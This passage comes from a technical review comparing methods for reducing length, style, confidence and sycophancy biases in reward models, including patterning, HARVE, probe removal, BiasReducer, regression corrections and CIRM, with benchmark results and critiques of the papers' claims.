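With the main three-loss target, the model lost almost exactly as much on Easy as it gained on Hard, including a steep drop on harmless requests that sound harmful. Removing only a style bonus should raise Hard by more than it lowers Easy, as in the invented example used earlier to explain RM-Bench, where Hard rose 33 points and Easy fell 23. The nearly equal gain and loss here, together with the small fall on Normal, suggest that the model also became slightly worse at judging content.

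On RM-Bench, the fifteen-loss target kept most of the gain on Hard, lost much less on Easy and raised the overall score. But its RewardBench 2 score fell three times as much, a difference far larger than standard errors of about half a point can explain.

The obvious explanation is overfitting to RM-Bench, which supplied both the goals and the test. Fifteen goals describe its prompts in more detail than three do. Some of the extra accuracy may come, for example, from learning what GPT-4o's mistakes look like in RM-Bench's maths answers, which would not help on RewardBench 2.

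But the fifteen-loss target also changed the training data more. Its weights varied more (a standard deviation of 0.92, against 0.56), and 18.1 per cent of them were negative, against 5.3 per cent. Negative weights reverse the labels, so about 13,500 pairs had their labels reversed, compared with about 3,900. Many of the original labels were presumably right, and training on their opposites could easily harm a model's general judgement. Scaling the fifteen-loss weights down until they varied as little as the others would help to separate the two explanations.

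A bias towards longer answers in RewardBench 2 can't explain the pattern, even though it would lower the score of any reward model that loses its own length bias. The three-loss target moved accuracy much further from Easy to Hard than the fifteen-loss target did, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score less.

Nearly a third of the training pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a collection in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answer and an untuned model wrote the rejected one. Wang and colleagues found these examples reasonable and generally beneficial. Patterning still reduced their weight, because they helped Easy more than Normal or Hard. They resemble pair D with a slight lean towards B, since they are useful for general judgement but not for this target.

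The milder three-loss target offers the best trade-off of the three. It gained nearly as much on Hard as the fifteen-loss target, with no measurable drop on RewardBench 2. But the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets and strengths, so all of these drops may be somewhat larger on a benchmark they hadn't consulted.

### Is it just a penalty on length?

Under the three-loss target, pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one tended to get less weight (correlation −0.23). When the two answers were similar in length, formatting made little difference to the weight. A developer might therefore hope to set the weights by length alone, without computing susceptibilities.

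Wang and colleagues tested length-based weights of a similar overall size to patterning's. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, Easy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4. In the same run, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered RewardBench 2 by 1.5. The length-based weights lost about 0.3 points on RewardBench 2 for each point gained on Hard, while patterning lost about 0.1. This was a single run at an untuned strength, and weaker length-based weights might have compared better. The comparison does show that patterning's weights contain useful information beyond length.

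### Using the same weights on other models

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and each new target requires a full retraining. The method would be far more practical if the weights worked on other reward models. Wang and colleagues used the weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model unchanged to train three others.

| Reward model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
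|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three losses | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| | Fifteen losses | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three losses | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| | Fifteen losses | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three losses | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| | Fifteen losses | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma family, the three-loss weights worked about as well on Hard as they had on the original model, but they lowered RewardBench 2 scores somewhat more. The milder weights also transferred. They raised Hard scores by 10.9 points for the 2B model and 10.1 points for the 27B model, and lowered RewardBench 2 scores by just over a point for each. A developer could therefore calculate weights on one model and use them on a model three times its size.

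On Llama, most of the benefit disappeared. The fifteen-loss weights gained only 1.9 points on Hard, which is within the range of chance, but still lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points. Across all four models, the drop on RewardBench 2 ranged from 4.0 to 6.5 points, while the gain on Hard ranged from 1.9 to 10.2. The harm seems to come from how the weights change the training data, whichever model is trained on it, and the benefit depends much more on the model. Anyone reusing weights across model families therefore needs to measure both.

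Patterning and the debiasing losses all try to get a better reward model from a fixed set of preference pairs. With more and better pairs, the trade-off between Easy and Hard can largely disappear. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series uses 26 million curated pairs. In figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce, its 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97.0 on Easy and 86.5 on Hard, and its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.3 and 54.8. The two patterned 9-billion-parameter Gemma models had Hard scores close to the smallest model's, but lower Easy scores of 73.6 and 82.0.

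## What does removing a bias direction from the reward head cost?

Removing a bias direction from the reward head seems to reduce general accuracy only slightly, but the evidence is limited. Only one of the three main studies used a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, where removing a length direction lowered the average score from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The other two report gains much larger than this drop, but only on targeted sets.

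All three use the edit described earlier, w′ = w − α(w·v)v, which subtracts a fraction α of the head's component along a bias direction v. They differ in how they find v and choose α.

| Method | Source of the direction | Edit strength | Check on general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | Pairs in which the reward model preferred a spoiled answer, about nine for each flaw | 1.1 to 2.5 | Flaws not targeted by the edit, and RM-Bench's Hard split |
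| Probes (Fein and colleagues) | Matched answers with and without a feature | 1 in most tests | RewardBench 2 |
| BiasReducer | Covariance between the hidden state and a learned measure of the feature | 0.125 to 2 | A limit on lost accuracy on ordinary preference pairs |

### HARVE and the answers that fool a reward model

*HARVE*, released by Liu and colleagues in June 2026, introduced an editing method and a targeted set, RewardHackBench. Each of the set's 1,203 pairs has a sound answer and a flawed one. Two attorneys drafted or revised the legal questions and their sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed legal answers are only 1 per cent longer on average, so a preference for longer answers can't explain why a reward model chooses them. The general pairs come from RewardBench's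 Chat Hard section.

| Category | What is wrong with the spoiled answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal: surface | Made-up sources, heavier legal jargon, or citations that don't support the point | 284 |
| Legal: reasoning | A missing part of a legal test, or a reversed burden of proof | 200 |
| Legal: sycophancy | Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes, disclaimers in place of an answer, or missing caveats | 300 |
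| General: off topic | A good answer to a neighbouring question or an altered instruction | 226 |
| General: style over substance | Confident errors, subtle errors, or an engaging answer that ignores the instruction | 193 |

One question is about a tenant who withheld rent over broken heating and mould. The sound answer sets out the possible defences, while the spoiled one gives much the same advice but backs it with citations that are invented or don't support it.

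Liu and colleagues used 157 legal pairs to find directions and 79 to choose the edit strength, then tested on the other 967, which included all the general pairs. For each of eight reward models, they targeted the three or four legal flaws that the model handled worst. The targets for every model included missing parts of a legal test and missing caveats.

The direction for a flaw comes from only the training pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly. It is the spoiled answer's hidden state minus the sound answer's, averaged over those pairs and scaled to length 1. On average, the model ranked nine of about twenty training pairs wrongly. In four cases it ranked only three wrongly, which is very little data for estimating a direction with thousands of coordinates.

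The directions for different flaws overlap, so adding up separate corrections would subtract the shared part more than once. If two directions were identical, for example, the edit would be twice as strong as intended. HARVE avoids this by finding perpendicular directions that span the same space. With P for the projection onto that space, the edit is

w′ = w − αPw

Computing the bias direction from only the pairs that fooled the model makes the edit remove a reward for spoiled answers rather than a penalty. Averaged over all the training pairs, the direction from sound to spoiled answers had a cosine of −0.05 with the reward head, so the head often penalised it already, and removing it would then have removed a useful penalty. With only the pairs that fooled the model, the cosine rose to 0.24. Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that these pairs better isolate what the model wrongly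 rewards, but the cosine had to be positive because the head, by definition, scores the spoiled answer higher in every such pair.

The best strength, α, was above 1 for all eight models because a strength of 1 only cancels the spoiled answers' average lead in the fooled pairs. Suppose that lead is 0.8 points for one flaw. The edit changes it to 0.8 × (1 − α), which is zero at α = 1, so the model still gets many of the pairs wrong. At α = 1.25 the sound answers lead by 0.2 points on average, and at α = 2.5, the strength chosen for RM-Mistral, they lead by 1.2.

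HARVE therefore does more than remove an unwanted preference. With a single direction, it adds a multiple of the average difference between sound and spoiled answers to w, which is nearly the same update as one step of ordinary training on the head with the same pairs. Some of the flaws in the spoiled answers are also mistakes in content. An answer that leaves out part of a legal test is wrong, so a head that learns to score it lower becomes slightly better at assessing legal answers as well as less biased.

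### What HARVE gained and lost

The averages in Liu and colleagues' text don't match their results table. According to the text, HARVE raised accuracy by 21.1 points on the targeted flaws and by 2.4 points on RM-Bench's Hard split. Averaging the table's results for the eight models gives gains of 24.0 and 5.3 points. For the baselines below, the team fine-tuned the same reward models on three or five ordinary preference pairs for every RewardHackBench pair.

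| Average change over eight models (points) | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 3:1 | +5.7 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 5:1 | +7.3 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| HARVE | +24.0 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that HARVE improved accuracy on the other flaws for all eight reward models, but their table shows accuracy falling on three. The drop was 0.4 points on GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 1.6 on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 on the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model. The 5:1 fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on any of the eight, and it beat HARVE on five.

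These losses are small, at about 3, 11 and 13 pairs out of nearly 700, but they occurred in three of the four models that had handled the untargeted flaws best before the edit. All three also got worse at the general pairs in which style hides a lack of substance, with the Skywork and InternLM2 models each losing 4.7 points, or nine pairs. The two models that had started with the lowest accuracy on untargeted flaws improved on them the most, by more than 4 points each. A developer with a strong reward model should therefore expect a less favourable result than the average.

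One model also accounts for about half of the average gain on RM-Bench. RM-Mistral, which had the strongest edit, rose by 20.7 points on the Hard split, while the other seven models rose by an average of 3.1. Liu and colleagues didn't report the Easy and Normal splits, so we can't tell how much of the rise reflects better judgement and how much reflects a new penalty on rich style. They also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

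The fine-tuning baselines were trained very lightly. The training sets had 628 or 942 pairs, only 157 of them from RewardHackBench, and three passes in batches of 16 amount to roughly 120 or 180 updates. The learning rate was a quarter of the one Bharadwaj and colleagues used in their repairs. Some models barely changed. For example, the 3:1 version of the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model improved by 0.4 points on its targeted flaws. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on RM-Mistral, where the 5:1 version gained 16.6 points on targeted flaws and 6.2 on the others. Heavier training might have narrowed HARVE's lead on other models too.

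The baselines also kept the reward head frozen, although the head is the only part that HARVE changes. Training only the head on the same fooled pairs would be a closer comparison. It would show whether HARVE's advantage comes from its geometry or just from adjusting the head, where a small change has the most direct effect.

### Is the bias just style?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether HARVE works by removing a general preference for style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the sound answers to questions outside the targeted flaws. The flaws' directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this style direction, so style accounted for roughly a sixth of their squared length. They then split each flaw's direction into parts parallel and perpendicular to the style direction, and compared three edits.

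| Direction removed | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| The part specific to the flaw | +5.3 | +0.7 |
| The whole direction | +16.7 | +2.1 |

Removing only the style direction did not help on average, and it seriously harmed one model. Accuracy for the smaller InternLM2 model (1.8 billion parameters) fell by 15.4 points on its targeted flaws and 11.2 points on the others. That model evidently used the style direction for good judgements as well as bad ones.

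Removing the whole direction raised accuracy far more than the other two edits combined. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But a linear head adds up each direction's contribution, so directions can't interact in the score. A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when a pair's ranking flips. If a spoiled answer leads by 1 point, 0.4 from style and 0.6 from the specific flaw, removing either part leaves it ahead. Removing both ties the two answers, and small differences between pairs then put many of the sound answers ahead. Whatever the explanation, the results support removing the whole direction.

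### Probes from matched answers

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) find each direction, which they call a *probe*, by comparing answers with and without a single feature. For uncertainty, they compare answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. The probe is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, scaled to length 1. Unlike HARVE's directions, it doesn't depend on which answers the reward model got wrong.

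The same formula can correct a length bias in either direction. It lowers the scores of longer answers if the head rewards length (w·v is positive) and raises them if the head penalises length (w·v is negative). The table shows the results of removing the length probe at full strength, as reported by Fein and colleagues. The first two columns give accuracy on their school mathematics pairs.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | RewardBench 2 |
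|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 89.4 → 89.5 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 26.4 → 24.2 |

The four newer models had the over-correction described earlier. Before the edit, they were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Removing the probe recovered much of that loss on three of them but little on the Skywork Llama model, and it barely changed accuracy on concise answers. The older DeBERTa model had the opposite fault, a bonus for length. Removing that bonus left its accuracy at about chance, whether the correct answer was padded or concise.

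The usual check for length bias, the correlation between score and length, would not have shown the improvement in the newer models and could even have made it look like damage. On RewardBench 2, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, although the edit had made that model much fairer to long correct answers.

The loss in general accuracy varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 had the largest gain on padded answers, 19.3 points, and lost 1.9 points on RewardBench 2. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10.4 points and lost none. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, but its score was already close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. Without DeBERTa, the average loss is about 0.7 points. Removing the length, position, uncertainty and confidence probes together lowered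 the newer models' scores by between 0 and 1.9 points.

Fein and colleagues describe these changes as non-inferior, but their test only rules out an average drop of 5 points or more. Their scores also seem to weight every prompt equally. They report 89.4 for the Skywork Llama model, while the benchmark's usual average of six domains is 84.1. Weighting the domain scores by number of prompts would give about 88.7, which is closer to the reported score. A serious loss in a small domain, such as precise instruction following, would therefore be hard to see in the average.

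### Removing a preference for confidence

Removing the uncertainty probe's direction worked even better. It almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, and no newer model lost more than 0.2 points on RewardBench 2.

The edit also made the models' preferences depend more on whether they could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Skywork Llama model originally scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one 99.7 per cent of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 98.6 per cent of the time when it couldn't. After the edit, the figures were 65.4 and 33.7 per cent. This is an improvement, but the model now scored a needlessly hedged version higher in about a third of the cases where it could identify the correct answer, a drawback that RewardBench 2 doesn't measure.

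An edit can destroy useful information, as the full results of the test with low, medium and high confidence labels show. The table gives the correlation, at different edit strengths, between the confidence label each reward model preferred and whether it got the question right.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
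| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full strength (α = 1) worked best for the two Qwen models but removed more than half of the useful signal from the two Llama models, probably because their preference for confident labels already carried information about the right answer, and the probe captured some of it along with the bias. At α = 1.5, almost no useful signal was left in any of the newer models. HARVE, by contrast, often worked best at 1.25 or above. Its directions come from labelled mistakes, so going past 1 pushes the head towards the better answers, whereas doing so with a confidence probe makes the model prefer less confident labels whether or not the answer is right.

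A developer therefore has to measure the useful signal as well as the unwanted preference. General accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements, since removing the confidence directions changed the newer models' RewardBench 2 scores by no more than 0.6 points.

### Why sycophancy resisted the edit

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with a suggestion in the user's question. They hoped that removing the probe's direction would stop a reward model from favouring a user's mistakes. Removing it reduced that problem a little but took away far more of the useful agreement.

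They measured two kinds of agreement. In the harmful kind, the reward model would have ranked the right answer first by itself but switched to the user's wrong suggestion. In the helpful kind, it would have been wrong by itself but followed the user's correct suggestion. Averaged over their five models and four question sets, the edit reduced harmful agreement from 44 to 38 per cent and helpful agreement from 51 to 27 per cent.

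In one case, removing the direction made both harmful and helpful agreement worse. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 accepted 88.7 per cent of wrong suggestions, up from 75.6 per cent, and its helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent. The best result was on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, where the harmful agreement of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but its helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent.

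The team looked for the cause by training linear classifiers on the hidden states. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the four newer models, the classifiers could tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC to between 0.51 and 0.77. That direction therefore carried most of the information about length in all but the smallest model, where the AUC fell only to 0.77.

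The classifiers had much more trouble telling harmful agreement from helpful agreement, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77 before any edit. The hidden state seems to represent agreement with the user in much the same way whether or not the user is right, so an edit along the agreement direction can only strengthen or weaken both kinds together.

Some of the lost agreement didn't reflect good judgement, because the reward model couldn't answer those questions by itself and was following a user who happened to be right. But users often have information that a reward model lacks, and a model that ignores what they say will score some good answers too low. The same trade-off could apply to other biases that depend on context. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the probes, later warned that removing one bias can push a policy towards a correlated one without any sign of this in benchmark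 accuracy.

### BiasReducer: setting a limit on lost accuracy

HARVE and the probes need a developer to choose the bias beforehand. In *BiasReducer* (September 2026), Liu and colleagues prepare edits for seven features and use data to choose which to apply. The features are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. BiasReducer-S applies a single edit, while BiasReducer-M combines up to four.

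The first step is to learn a number that tracks each feature. A small network takes the difference between two answers' hidden states, turns it into a list of numbers, sets the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero and tries to reconstruct the original difference from the rest. This is a form of *sparse autoencoder*, which researchers use to find interpretable features inside a model. Normally, nobody decides in advance what each number in the list will represent. Here, the team reserves one number for each feature and trains it in two ways:

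- Natural pairs teach it to follow a measurable difference, such as the difference in word count.
- Controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version of an answer, teach it which direction means more of the feature.

Another reserved number captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that traces of the rewriting process aren't mistaken for length or confidence. On held-out data, the numbers correlated only loosely with the features they were meant to track, averaging 0.55, compared with 0.26 for a sparse autoencoder without this supervision.

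The second step is to turn the number z for a feature into a direction for the edit. BiasReducer uses the covariance between z and the hidden state, C = Cov(h, z), across ordinary answers. The edited head is

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

which is the same edit as before, with λ in place of α and C scaled to length 1. The covariance between the new score and z is (1 − λ)(w·C), so at λ = 1 the score no longer has any linear relationship with the learned measure of the feature. The choice of direction is important. When the team instead used the direction by which the autoencoder reconstructs the feature, the average gains on the three test sets were only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

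If longer answers tend to be better in the source data, the covariance direction C will point partly towards quality. He and colleagues identified the same weakness in concept erasure. BiasReducer limits the damage instead of using their remedy.

### How the limit works

For each feature, the team tries twelve strengths, λ, between 0.125 and 2. They rule out any that lowers accuracy by more than 2 points on 13,172 held-out pairs from the source preference data, then choose the one that changes the scores most. Because the change in the scores is proportional to λ, this is always the largest strength within the limit. The method therefore allows a loss of up to 2 points of ordinary accuracy, even if a milder edit would work nearly as well. When BiasReducer-M combines several edits, the same limit applies to all of them together.

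The limit more than halved the gains for GRM-8B, a reward model based on Llama 3.1. With λ fixed at 1, a single edit raised its accuracy by 22.8 points on RM-Bench's Hard split and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of real chatbot answers in which voters preferred the plainer one. With the limit in force, the gains were 9.2 and 8.4 points. A developer looking only at the targeted sets would have chosen the stronger edit, but it must have lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than 2 points, since the method always takes the largest strength allowed.

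The limit applies only to average accuracy, so it can miss a large loss in one ability. If code made up 5 per cent of the source pairs, a 40-point drop in accuracy on code would lower the average by only 2 points, and the edit would still pass. Because people prefer longer answers, the source labels may also make a harmless edit look harmful. Setting a separate limit for each domain and measuring accuracy on pairs with matching styles would deal with both problems.

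### Choosing the edits for each dataset

In the last step, BiasReducer chooses which edits to apply to a new set of answers, without data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the features by how strongly the original scores vary with each one, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. BiasReducer-S applies only the edit with the best total, while BiasReducer-M applies edits in order, starting with the best.

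Liu and colleagues compared both versions with two baselines that fine-tune the same five reward models. One adapts the RRM method, which adds answers taken from other prompts. The other trains on the controlled rewrites mixed with ordinary preference pairs.

| Average gain over five models (points) | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rewrites | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
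| RRM-style fine-tuning | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| One fixed edit, chosen on source data | +6.6 | +10.1 | +1.0 |
| BiasReducer-S | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| BiasReducer-M | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

BiasReducer-M had the highest average on all three test sets, although RRM-style fine-tuning beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. But the comparison favours BiasReducer, because it may use a different reward head for each test set and for each of the seven kinds of bias in JudgeBiasBench, while each fine-tuned model uses the same weights throughout.

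The row for a fixed edit better indicates what a developer would get from a single repaired model. That edit still beat both kinds of fine-tuning on RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, but it gained only 1.0 point on JudgeBiasBench, far less than either. Much of BiasReducer's advantage on JudgeBiasBench, the broadest of the three sets, therefore comes from changing the edit to suit the bias. A developer could do this only if answers with different biases arrived in separate batches. The batches needn't be large. With 100 pairs from each JudgeBiasBench subset, BiasReducer-S chose the same feature as with the full set 89 per cent of the time.

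The feature names also may not fully describe what the edits change. For the smallest of the five reward models, the sycophancy edit ranked highest on RM-Bench Hard, although RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. The same edit raised GRM-8B's accuracy there by 11.0 points. The "sycophancy" direction must therefore affect how the head scores style or some other difference between the answers.

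This makes it harder to say whether BiasReducer has overcome the problem that Fein and colleagues found with sycophancy. In JudgeBiasBench, the flattering answer is always the worse one, so a reward model can mark down every answer that agrees with the user without lowering its score. Testing the edited models on users who are right as well as wrong would show whether the models still reward helpful agreement.

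## What does correcting scores or neurons at scoring time cost?

The harm a correction does depends mostly on how strongly it pushes against the bias. Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones without changing the overall RM-Bench score. A small fixed length penalty did much less harm in the same tests. CIRM and SteerRM change a reward model's internal activity instead of its finished scores. CIRM did almost no harm but left nearly all of the bias in place, while SteerRM usually gained more on the Hard split than it lost on the Easy split.

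### Two ways to subtract length from a score

The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the score for every character. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to training chatbots with reward models, uses

r′ = r − 0.001 × number of characters

so an extra 400 characters costs an answer 0.4 points. Whether that is a large penalty depends on the reward model, because scores have no common scale. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX scored a false but nicely formatted answer about autumn leaves just 0.016 points above a correct one. An extra 16 characters would be enough to cancel that lead. In a model whose scores typically differ by hundreds of points, the same penalty would hardly ever change a ranking.

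Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. Their method, locally weighted regression, works in four steps:

1. For each answer, find the other answers closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line that relates their scores to their lengths, giving the closest answers the most weight.
3. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the line.
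4. Subtract the line's prediction at this answer's length from its score.

Suppose a 1,000-character answer scores 1.4 and a 400-character answer to the same question scores 0.9. If the line predicts 1.2 for the longer answer and 0.5 for the shorter one, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The fixed penalty would also rank it higher, but by only 0.1. The regression adapts to each model's scale and takes 30 seconds on one ordinary processor to correct 300,000 scores.

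The regression also relies on the strong assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better on average, it subtracts the part of the score that reflects their quality along with the bias. Fein and colleagues aim only to remove the effect of length on scores among equally correct answers, so scores and length can still be related overall.

### The same average before and after

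Shinoda and colleagues tested both corrections and their own method, CIRM, on two reward models: GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX, a Llama 3 model with about 8 billion. The table gives the models' accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the richer style in the Easy split and the plainer style in the Hard split.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
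|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| | Regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| | Length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| | CIRM | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| | Regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| | Length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| | CIRM | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

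The regression lowered FsfairX's score by 28.8 points on Easy and 1.6 on Normal but raised it by 30.3 on Hard, so its overall score barely changed. The corrected model is still very different from the original. Each split has 3,981 comparisons, so if all of them counted equally, the corrected model would get about 1,150 fewer right on Easy and about 1,200 more right on Hard.

Before the regression, FsfairX scored 38.6 points higher on Easy than on Hard. Afterwards it scored 20.4 points lower on Easy than on Hard, so it now favours plainer answers. Its Hard score is also higher than its Normal score, which would not happen if the model ignored style. At some weaker setting of the regression, the Easy and Hard scores would have been equal and the overall score would probably have been higher.

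For GRM, the regression came close to that balance, with Easy and Hard 2.6 points apart. But the overall score rose by less than a point, because all three splits ended at or below 70.2, while the uncorrected model had scored 71.5 on Normal. Two answers in the same style still differ somewhat in length, so the correction can also reverse correct verdicts on the Normal split. The average gap can also be near zero when the correction is too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

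The fixed penalty did better on this benchmark, raising the overall score by 1.0 point for GRM and 1.7 for FsfairX with no loss on Normal. But it removed only part of the bias, and both models were still well over 20 points more accurate on Easy than on Hard.

### Why the regression overshoots

Huang and colleagues fit one line to answers from many prompts, so the line mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

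Suppose answers to simple questions average 200 characters and a score of 2.0, while answers to hard questions average 2,000 characters and a score of 0.2. A line fitted to these scores falls by 0.001 points per character. Even if scores don't depend on length within either group, subtracting the line introduces a bias toward longer answers, giving a 2,300-character answer a 0.3-point advantage over a 2,000-character answer to the same hard question.

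Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of failure when they applied the regression to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended chat prompts, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than before. On school mathematics, the correlations within prompts became positive for all five models, and were larger in size than before for the same four.

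The regression line depends on the answers used to fit it, so the correction can also change direction between datasets. The regression pushed GRM strongly towards shorter answers on RM-Bench, but slightly towards longer ones on RewardBench. On RewardBench, GRM's accuracy rose from 89.9 to 90.6 per cent when the longer answer was better and fell from 89.3 to 88.4 per cent when the shorter answer was better.

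Huang and colleagues' own results on RewardBench look much better. Over 33 reward models, the regression raised the average score by 2.9 points, or 3.1 when they applied the length penalty first. It lowered only five models' scores, by about a point at most. But they also report that always choosing the shorter answer scores 60 per cent on RewardBench and 90 per cent on its Chat Hard section, so some over-correction raises scores on this benchmark. When they varied the strength of the regression, the average score was highest at 1.4 times the strength that removes the correlation with length.

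The measured effect of the regression can depend on the benchmark. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on Shinoda and colleagues' RewardBench test pairs from 86.7 to 90.1 per cent, but did not improve the model's overall RM-Bench score. Huang and colleagues warn that a correction can reverse equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts and leave accuracy unchanged, so they also counted the reversals. They found that the regression changed fewer verdicts in models with a weaker length bias.

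The assumption about length and quality looks especially doubtful in mathematics, where a longer step may contain more of the necessary working. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both corrections on a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The model was used to pick the best of 16 solutions from three language models on two sets of problems. The length penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in each of the six tests. The regression lowered it in all six, by 1.4 to 8.4 points. Both corrections were baselines for the paper's own method, so better tuning might have reduced the losses.

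### CIRM: a small cost for a small change

CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models) targets individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five bias-related features of an answer: its length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues measured each neuron's rank correlation with each feature on 500 RewardBench samples, then selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations for each feature.

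When the edited model scores an answer, it replaces each selected neuron's activity with that neuron's median over the 500 samples. If a neuron has an activity of 3.0 for a long answer, 1.0 for a short one and a median of 1.8, its activity is set to 1.8 for both, so it can no longer contribute to the difference between their scores. Any useful information the neuron carried is also lost, but other neurons still respond to the text.

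Shinoda and colleagues say that CIRM reduces sensitivity to these features "without inducing performance trade-offs". The Easy scores support the claim about trade-offs, since GRM lost 0.5 points and FsfairX gained 0.5. The evidence for reduced sensitivity is weak. Hard accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and grew from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX.

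On RewardBench, CIRM improved both models' accuracy by 0.08 to 0.23 points, whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The researchers present this as avoiding the usual trade-off, but each of the four gains amounts to at most about five more pairs ranked correctly. Accuracy fell for both models when the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph breaks were one of the features CIRM targeted.

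The size of the edit probably explains much of this. CIRM changed 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7 per cent of the total, but only 1,900 in FsfairX, or 0.085 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why the Hard score fell for FsfairX. They chose the number of neurons for each model by searching 100 combinations of settings on the same 500 samples they used to identify the neurons.

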